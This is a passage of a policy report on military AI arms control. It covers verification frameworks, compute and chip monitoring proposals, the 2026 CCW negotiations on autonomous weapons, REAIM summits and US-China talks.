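- The development process. A country that builds nuclear power stations acquires much of what it would need for a bomb.
- Doctrine and deployment, meaning where and how armed forces use the technology. Armies put nuclear missiles in underground silos, while space agencies launch rockets from open pads.
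- Conversion speed, or how quickly someone could turn the civilian version into a weapon.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on how many tasks the technology performs and on its marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread into more products and places. An inspector who visits a factory to check for banned armed drones may also learn about the country's other military drones and its commercial designs. In the inequality, low distinguishability raises the amount of monitoring needed, and high integration lowers the amount a state can tolerate.

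The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production after the First World War. Allied inspectors had to distinguish machinery for making weapons from machinery for general use in a country with about 7,000 factories, and Rheinmetall still made artillery under cover of railway work. Germany had to accept repeated surprise visits because it had lost the war, but neither the United States nor China would be negotiating as a defeated country.

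To test the idea more widely, Vaynman and Volpe collected 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms in the modern era. They drew on existing lists and checked them against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They wrote a case study of each technology and rated its distinguishability and integration as high or low. Their codebook lists questions but has no formula for combining the answers, so they judged which attributes mattered most. Five technologies changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

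| | Niche | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States limited many of them, relying on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreement is possible if states accept intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

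They call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed category, because the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Missiles and space rockets looked alike and used the same launch sites, so the United States demanded on-site inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in silos, American analysts could tell them from space rockets, and the two countries agreed on limits without on-site inspections.

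Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the 1970s spacecraft had become able to approach and repair satellites, which meant they could also wreck them. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons, and the United States refused. Relations also worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but the first round had already stalled by then, and the same governments had signed a missile agreement in June of that year.

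### What the study implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors would need access to the inner workings of a system to tell whether it was military, and states would refuse because inspectors could learn from the same algorithms how other weapons and commercial products work.

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, though. The study excludes components, production methods and anything that only improves other weapons, a rule that would also exclude AI. Vaynman and Volpe give quick ratings to a few excluded technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, which they consider hard to distinguish and widely used. They warn against counting these cases as evidence for the theory, since states had little reason to limit them. The same could be said of motor vehicles, one of only five cases in the dead zone.

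Vaynman and Volpe also estimate the effect of technology with everything else held equal, but other factors vary in real negotiations. One cell has two cases and another has five, so changing a single rating can alter the pattern. They count chemical technology as niche because chemical weapons have a narrow military role, even though the civilian chemical industry is widespread. They count modern biotechnology as widely used, although they describe biological weapons in much the same way. If they had classed both as widely used, the dead zone would include the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a working inspection system. "Dead zone" is therefore too strong a name for what looks more like a region where agreements are rare and hard to check.

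They advise relying on rules of conduct for such technologies, even though other states can then respond only after the damage is done. Outsiders can check such rules when the behavior is visible, as with ships at sea, but a rule requiring human control is much harder to check because those hit by a strike can't tell whether an officer approved it. The US government said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping both believed humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

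The term "AI" also covers things that belong in different parts of the table. Vaynman and Volpe did not rate the following three, so the placements are only illustrative.

A large training cluster, a building with thousands of AI chips, is easy to spot, but the same chips can train a customer-service model one week and a targeting model the next. They may also be serving commercial customers and intelligence agencies. A treaty that banned only military training would put the cluster in the dead zone, where inspectors can't tell military from civilian use without access that could expose secrets. If the treaty instead limited every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to know what a run was for. The cluster would then be more like a warship, which inspectors can recognize without learning the secrets inside.

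A trained model's parameters are stored in a file that someone can copy in minutes. The same file might draft advertisements or sort intercepted messages, depending on the instructions it is given. Inspecting it could require a company to hand over its most valuable trade secret. Trained models are therefore the clearest example of the dead zone. Redrafting the rule helps less here, because a total ban on possessing the file would be just as hard to check.

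Inspectors cannot see targeting software by looking at a drone, and an army could install it through an update after they had left. Examining the software itself would reveal more, because a program trained to recognize tanks has few civilian uses. But an enemy who examined it could also learn which camouflage defeats it. If an army uses the software in only one specialized weapon, the software resembles nuclear technology, whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish but which remains niche. If the army installs it in every drone it owns, the software falls into the dead zone of technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used. The second outcome seems more likely because software is easy to copy.

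### Nuclear and biological inspections

Nuclear inspections show that states can verify limits on a technology whose military and civilian uses look alike. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with this. A state declares the amount and location of its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure the material, compare it with the accounts, check the layout of each plant and keep parts of it under surveillance. To find undeclared sites, the agency combines its own information with tips from national intelligence services and investigates suspicious places.

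States accepted nuclear inspections partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no wider military concerns. They also saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of the nuclear inspection system, though it has faced few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier version concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite those inspections, so governments greatly strengthened the system.

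The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining it. Compliance is difficult to check because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

Governments tried to add inspections by negotiating a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. According to Daley, disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research on biological weapons and export controls all contributed to the failure. These are ordinary political disputes, which the technology made harder to resolve but did not decide. Chemical companies also had trade secrets, yet governments agreed on chemical inspections in 1993.

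Politics also determines how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. A negotiation over AI would face similar questions, such as how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find and how quickly.

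### Counting chips

The strongest argument that compliance can be checked is that training a leading AI model takes a great deal of equipment, which inspectors can count. Under a treaty based on hardware, inspectors would track the chips and check what the owners did with them, without having to sort military AI from civilian AI.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals of this kind and divides the work into three tasks: following new chips from the factory to a monitored data center, watching the chips already in monitored data centers, and finding chips that nobody declared. The first task looks feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the specialized memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

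*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence about the monitored data centers. Security features in the chips could record what the chips do, devices on the network could copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors could then rerun samples of the declared work and check whether that work accounts for all the computing done. For example, if the power sensors showed that a cluster had run at full capacity for 90 days, and the declared work needed only 60, the owner would have to account for the other 30. Each source could provide separate evidence, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once.

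Undeclared chips are harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but perhaps a million are not. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and a public catalogue of the largest data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips.

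Searching from the air finds large sites but misses small ones. The table gives sizes in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Size | Power | What an observer sees from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 chips | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
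| 100 chips | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In one test, a program that looked for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may detect more. They also cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a site that a state deliberately hid might be harder to find.

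How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals would cap the total number of calculations in a training run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Suppose a hidden cluster has 10,000 H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion calculations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed. The cluster would pass the lowest cap in about three days but would need about eight years to reach the highest. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, which would push negotiators toward lower caps, which are harder to enforce.

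Data-center inspections could also expose secrets. Daley warns that inspectors might learn how fast a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. Better analysis increases this risk, because software that can detect a prohibited run from a data center's records can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. A state that fears this will release less data, and its rival will then have more doubts and ask for more access.

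Baker is more hopeful, noting that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy sites and that the superpowers exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if engineers first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' data. The disagreement is over whether an inspected state can prove that a training run stayed within the limit without revealing anything else. Cryptographic methods may make this possible, but Daley says nobody has shown that they would work across a whole inspection system against a determined state.

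### What exists in 2026

Most of this technology is at the research stage. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could begin on-site inspections of data centers now, but inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding checks, which are meant to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. Baker and colleagues likewise report that many of the devices they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expect cheaters could get around the chip-based and network-based methods until research advances. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer method, which is to record traffic on the cable between a data center and the outside world. The recording would give inspectors raw evidence, which they would still have to check against the rules.

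Export controls may provide the first large trial of methods for checking compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes inspecting foreign data centers by video and asking buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A buyer who had secretly resold the chips could not return them. The paper presents these checks partly as practice for later international agreements. In nuclear verification, too, each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one.

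The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November that the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them.

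The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the government a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets officials choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler can move chips before the auditors arrive. That seems right, although this wording would still allow officials to schedule audits unpredictably.

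The bill would let the United States check on chips it had sold to other countries, without opening American data centers to inspection. Mutual inspection is much further off. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but each government chooses what to report. Researchers from both countries have begun to study verification together, as in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), though there is no treaty yet to verify.

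### Large training runs and small models

Even a complete system would mostly cover the largest models. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. That includes training a leading model and running it for very large numbers of users, but not running a small model on a laptop or a drone. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis.

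Many military uses of AI would be hard to check under a treaty that limits hardware. Such a treaty might slow the training of a model, but it would not show whether an army was using a copy to choose targets.

Small secret data centers are a less serious problem for limits on frontier development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a cheater with only a few hidden chips would still want to use the large monitored clusters, which hold most of the computing power. However, training is becoming a less reliable measure of what a model can do. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain abilities by using more computing power to answer a question, with no new training run for inspectors to find. Daley therefore defends monitoring large training runs, at least in the near term, as a way for rivals to warn each other about new developments rather than as a way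 to control AI capabilities as such.

### When states have accepted verification

Strong verification has been unusual even for weapons that are easier to count than AI. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 in an Uppsala University database. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Others only let parties consult each other or report on themselves. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

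The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its categories should be read with some caution. For example, the zero for the 2000s is doubtful because a 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept IAEA inspections. The decline after the 1990s is still clear.

Wan and colleagues conclude that states built the most durable verification systems when they had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. They think military AI may soon offer a comparable opportunity. The end of the Cold War explains the timing equally well, because Washington and Moscow had less to fear from each other's inspectors and could tolerate more monitoring. If that was the main reason, greater alarm about AI will not be enough to produce inspections, because it could also make the United States and China more protective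 of their data centers.

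## Getting states to agree

The longest-running talks between governments on limiting military AI are in Geneva, where members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The convention has 128 members, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, and they add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they decide to restrict. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, so the convention seemed a sensible place to deal with autonomous weapons before armies came to rely on them. At their five-yearly review conference in November 2026, members agreed to draft a text on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be binding.

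### How one government can block a decision

Members of the CCW decide by consensus. The chair presents a proposal and, if nobody objects, declares it adopted without a vote. A government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but a single objection can block it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons has to get past this rule several times:

1. Members adopt an agenda and rules of procedure, which normally opens the formal meeting.
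2. The Group of Governmental Experts agrees on a report.
3. Members of the convention agree on a mandate, which sets out what the experts may draft next.
4. The experts agree on the draft and on what legal form to recommend.
5. Members adopt the draft as a protocol.

Any agreement states reach during negotiations is also provisional. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), includes the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation can therefore reopen a paragraph it accepted months earlier.

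Even after the fifth step, a protocol binds only the states that join it. A government that only wants to keep its own autonomous weapons could stay out and let other states adopt the treaty. It may still prefer to block the treaty early, because a treaty can give a weapon a bad reputation and make allies reluctant to help with it.

Russia has used the first step repeatedly. In November 2023 it objected to the participation of observers, who include campaign groups, and the members held their whole annual meeting informally, according to *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program that supports a treaty. The same thing happened a year later, when Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections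 to Civil Society*). *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes another dispute over observers' rights on the opening day of the 2026 conference.

These objections took up time and moved much of the bargaining into private talks, but the meetings still made decisions. The 2026 conference adopted a final document even though it never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

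### Twelve years of talks

In 2013 the members asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the 2016 review conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles from the group, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

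In 2023 the group got the more specific task of formulating, "by consensus", elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (decision quoted in CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). "Elements" are pieces that a later text might use, and an "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a voluntary code. The mandate therefore let governments work on possible rules for three years without saying whether they supported adopting any.

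In March 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026). The experts adopted their report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the most detailed account of the report and of what the review conference did with it. The experts describe autonomous weapons in much the usual way, but they exclude cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing. That would probably leave out most of the target-tracking drones in Ukraine.

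According to the report, states should keep the use of autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility for that use cannot pass to a machine. States should limit the kinds of target and the duration and area of an operation, and make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily.

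These are sensible instructions for a commander, but they prohibit very little. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, pointed out in a working paper that the experts had agreed on general principles of humanitarian law but not on prohibitions. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose behavior users can't predict. It said the second ban had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

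Some governments accepted the September report but denied that it changed anything. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become a step toward a binding instrument.

### What governments wanted

The United States argued for a text without legal force. In a working paper of November 4, it said governments could revise such a text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031, a timetable that does not fit well with its argument about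 speed.

Russia opposed restrictions of any kind for now. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called it "premature" to say the time had come for them. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia also holds that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and argued in a 2024 paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

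China's position is harder to classify. It has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. A paper it submitted in 2022 listed features such as being impossible to switch off and evolving beyond what humans expect. Few commanders would want a weapon like that, so China would give up little under the ban and could still develop almost everything that worries other governments. China abstained when a UN committee voted in October 2026 on whether to call for negotiations.

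The European Union wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" and left the legal form open, according to EconoTimes. Among its members, France and Germany have long favored a two-tier approach that would ban weapons outside human control and regulate the rest. Austria, Belgium and Ireland went further and joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in asking for a new protocol within a year. These seven argued that governments should settle their remaining differences in a negotiation instead of repeating earlier discussions. The wider majority's reason, according to Jurist, is that governments did not design the laws of war for targeting decisions made by machines. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding instrument.

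The table, drawn from the conference papers as 日本時事新聞 reported them, compares the main proposals with the result.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
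| Adopted | An instrument whose nature stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### How the mandate shrank

The compromise proposal began the week with a clear majority behind it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how its wording changed before the conference ended in the early hours of Saturday, November 21:

| When | Wording on the table |
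|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly spells out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; later, an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
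| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

At each step the majority gave something up in the hope that Russia and the United States would accept the rest. The 2 a.m. version no longer included a promise of a binding text. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were removed. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

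Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that wants a treaty, and parts of this account rest on what people said outside a closed meeting. The outline is still credible because the events it describes lead to the wording the conference adopted, and Jurist also names the United States and Russia as the main opponents. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026), a report from Singapore's public broadcaster, adds Israel to the list, while the UN's final document does not name any opponents.

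Consensus gives the least willing government the most influence. By Saturday morning it hardly mattered whether the United States could have accepted the word "negotiate", because Russia could not. Consensus also lets other reluctant governments stay silent while another objects, so the outcome doesn't show how many would have blocked a stronger text.

### What the final document provides

According to 日本時事新聞's reading of the version the UN disarmament office posted as adopted, the experts are to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and how to put them into practice. The experts will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. They will then recommend a legal form, including whether members should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

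The document obliges the experts to deliver a report to the members' 2028 meeting, but they could fulfill the mandate by restating existing law. CNA's summary, that the members had pledged to develop new rules within two years, therefore overstates the commitment. The conference also endorsed the elements from September as a basis for the work, so Løvold's verdict that the instrument has "no clear content" is too harsh.

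The outcome is a small advance on the 2023 mandate. The experts used to collect elements for a text. They will now write the text itself, and they have two years instead of three. They will meet formally for 20 days in total, while the seven states wanted 25 days in 2027 alone. The first session starts on March 1, 2027.

Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" may matter less than it seems. In 2019, on a proposal led by Russia itself, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's specifies only an instrument, and any government that doesn't want a protocol can block the recommendation in 2028.

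Participants disagreed about how good the result was. The foreign ministry of Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions fit the text, but the Swiss were comparing the result with the previous twelve years, and the ICRC with what most governments had asked for that week.

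### What the counts of supporters measure

Campaigners and journalists cite several figures for support among states. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported a joint statement by 42 states. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 in August 2026 and 98 midway through the review conference. The largest figure comes from the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where all UN members can vote.

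| States | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | September 2025 | States that said they were ready to move toward negotiations based on the experts' draft |
| Over 70 | August 2026 | States that had said much the same; 66 of them belonged to the CCW |
| 163 | October 2026 | UN members that voted to call on CCW members to move to negotiating an instrument |
| 98 | November 2026 | States supporting, or open to, negotiating a binding instrument |

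Support for a treaty is weaker than the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests. Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, and a government can be open to negotiations without having decided to sign the result. Declaring support also commits a government to little when everyone expects Russia to object. Some of the 98 might have hesitated if their support had been enough to start negotiations.

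The 163 votes show wide support for a weaker proposition. Five states voted against the October resolution (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained. The resolution is a recommendation and does not bind states. More than 60 UN members, including North Korea, do not belong to the CCW, so they could vote in New York but have no part in the decision in Geneva. The change in which states opposed the resolution is perhaps more informative than the total. In the equivalent committee vote in 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and the United States voted in favor.

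### What a majority vote would have changed

If the CCW had decided by vote, the 98 states could have started negotiations on a protocol in 2027. Assuming all of them were members and kept to their positions, they would have had 77 percent of the votes, enough for a two-thirds majority. The consensus rule therefore explains why there is no negotiating mandate. It also partly explains why the drafts are weak, since the majority kept removing content to win over governments that in the end accepted very little.

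The consensus rule does not explain why the United States and Russia object, and a vote would not have made them join. In 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. A majority treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have more effect, since many of the states in favor could build or buy such weapons, but it would start without some of the armies most likely to use them. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated outside the CCW, started with the same gap.

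Consensus does not always prevent agreement. The members adopted the ban on blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, and a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. Two conditions that did not depend on the voting rule helped the laser ban. Armies could easily give up the weapons, and relations between Washington and Moscow were far better in 1995 than in 2026.

The United States and Russia ended up on the same side in Geneva, so "rivalry" may not be quite the right word for what remains. Each may be holding back from an agreement because it fears what the other will build, or because it wants the weapons whatever the other does. Their votes look the same either way, but only the first motive leaves room for a deal, because both would be better off if both stopped and could check on each other.

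Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. One possibility is the General Assembly, which can open negotiations by majority. On November 23, two days after the conference ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks in general, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. In 2023 he had asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but they have not begun to negotiate one. His deadlines put pressure on governments but give them no new reason to agree.

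### Summits without a veto

A separate series of summits, on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), is a rough test of how much the veto matters. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, and governments have met in The Hague (February 2023), Seoul (September 2024) and A Coruña, Spain (February 2026). Each state decides separately whether to endorse the final declaration, so no state can block it for the others, and it is not legally binding. If the consensus rule and the fear of legal obligations were the main obstacles, the major powers should find these declarations easy to endorse.

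More than 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action in The Hague. About the same number endorsed the more detailed blueprint in Seoul, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed at first, and neither the United States nor China did, although the document mostly affirmed general principles such as human responsibility for weapons that use AI. States could still add their names afterward.

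The decline suggests that the main obstacle is the large military powers' unwillingness to commit. They turned down a voluntary text that no other government could have enforced against them. But three summits are a small sample, and the American reversal followed a change of president. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has also resisted international statements on civilian AI, so its refusal may have had little to do with weapons. The summits also provide little evidence about Russia, which the Dutch hosts did not invite in 2023.

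At the summits, governments were able to write three non-binding documents in three years, and they could discuss all of military AI instead of only lethal autonomous weapons. This supports the American argument that voluntary texts are quick to produce and revise, but states can abandon them just as quickly. The United States endorsed the first two documents and declined the third 17 months later, without having to withdraw from anything.

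### The case against AI arms control

Opponents of new limits make several arguments, some of which count against any treaty and some only against a badly drafted one.

The most serious objection is that a treaty would restrain only the states that keep their promises. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument for Japan. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a protocol that none of them joined would bind Japan but not its neighbors. The Japanese government told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, but that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. It also thought states with advanced technology had to take part. Recent events in Europe support the concern. Five countries that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, have left the landmine treaty because they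 think they may need mines to stop an invasion.

Supporters can reply that a treaty could avoid exposing its members in this way by taking effect only after particular states have joined, or by letting members withdraw at short notice if a neighbor deploys the banned weapon. But the first clause gives the named states a veto again, and the second makes the treaty weakest when a war is approaching. A better approach is to ban only weapons that members would not want even if an enemy had them. An army gains little from a weapon whose behavior its own soldiers can't predict. On this reasoning, the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is easier to defend than its proposed ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

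Opponents also argue that new limits could lead to more deaths. The United States says that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise, and a defensive gun that shoots down missiles protects everyone nearby. This is a good argument against prohibiting autonomy altogether, but the main proposals would not do that. The ICRC wants to prohibit two categories of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest, which would leave missile defenses legal.

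Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, so another objection is that existing law is enough. But the experts needed three years to agree on a general account of how the law applies to autonomous weapons, and the new mandate gives them two more to work out the details. If governments disagree this much in peacetime, officers are unlikely to read the law the same way during a war. Clarifying the law would be useful, though a non-binding document could do that too.

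Russia's claim that limits are premature is weaker, since states also banned blinding lasers preemptively. Uncertainty about the technology is a reason to keep the rule narrow.

States could also cheat, because limits on autonomy in weapons are very hard to verify. This is a strong reason not to rely on a treaty for security, but a weaker reason to have no rules at all. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, has 111 members and no inspectors. However, its members gain little by breaking it, and states might gain more by breaking rules on autonomous weapons.

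### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Talks between two countries also need everyone's consent, but only two governments have to give it, and they can choose a single question on which their interests overlap. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

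China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint two months earlier, although the blueprint also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China may have objected to its many other provisions, or to the fact that American allies had organized the summit that produced it, rather than to that principle.

The two governments have since gone somewhat further, at least on paper, with the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 and the American statement in November about Trump and Xi's shared view of military AI. That statement covers far more decisions than the 2024 one, but it is vaguer about what a human has to do, so an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds has arguably taken part.

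None of this limits the number or type of weapons either side may have. An incident channel could still help in a crisis. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship because of a software fault, China could say so quickly, and the United States would have some reason to wait before responding. This would help only if American officials believed the message, and they would have only minutes to judge whether it was true.

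The nuclear commitment is probably the firmest of these steps, because neither government is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, so after the 2024 statement Russia was the only nuclear-armed permanent member of the Security Council that had not made one.

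## Responsible innovation inside laboratories, companies and universities

While governments negotiate, researchers and engineers decide what to build, what to publish and who can have it. Responsible innovation means considering possible harms when making those decisions, early enough to change the design. The idea spread through European research policy in the 2010s, and nanotechnology was among its first uses. It entered disarmament policy in 2018, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres pledged to work with scientists, engineers and companies to keep new technology peaceful.

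The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) then ran a pilot scheme in the Asia-Pacific region for students of AI and related subjects. Boulanin and colleagues report that UNODA chose students because companies were reluctant to take part in pure disarmament activities, and because engineers might retain what they learned throughout their careers.

### From a possible harm to a decision

The procedure has three steps. Those involved first find out what their work might lead to and what else they could do. They then weigh the likely results against social needs and moral values. Finally, they turn their conclusions into design requirements, which they treat like limits on weight or cost. They repeat these steps as the project moves from research to product, since some harms appear only once there are customers.

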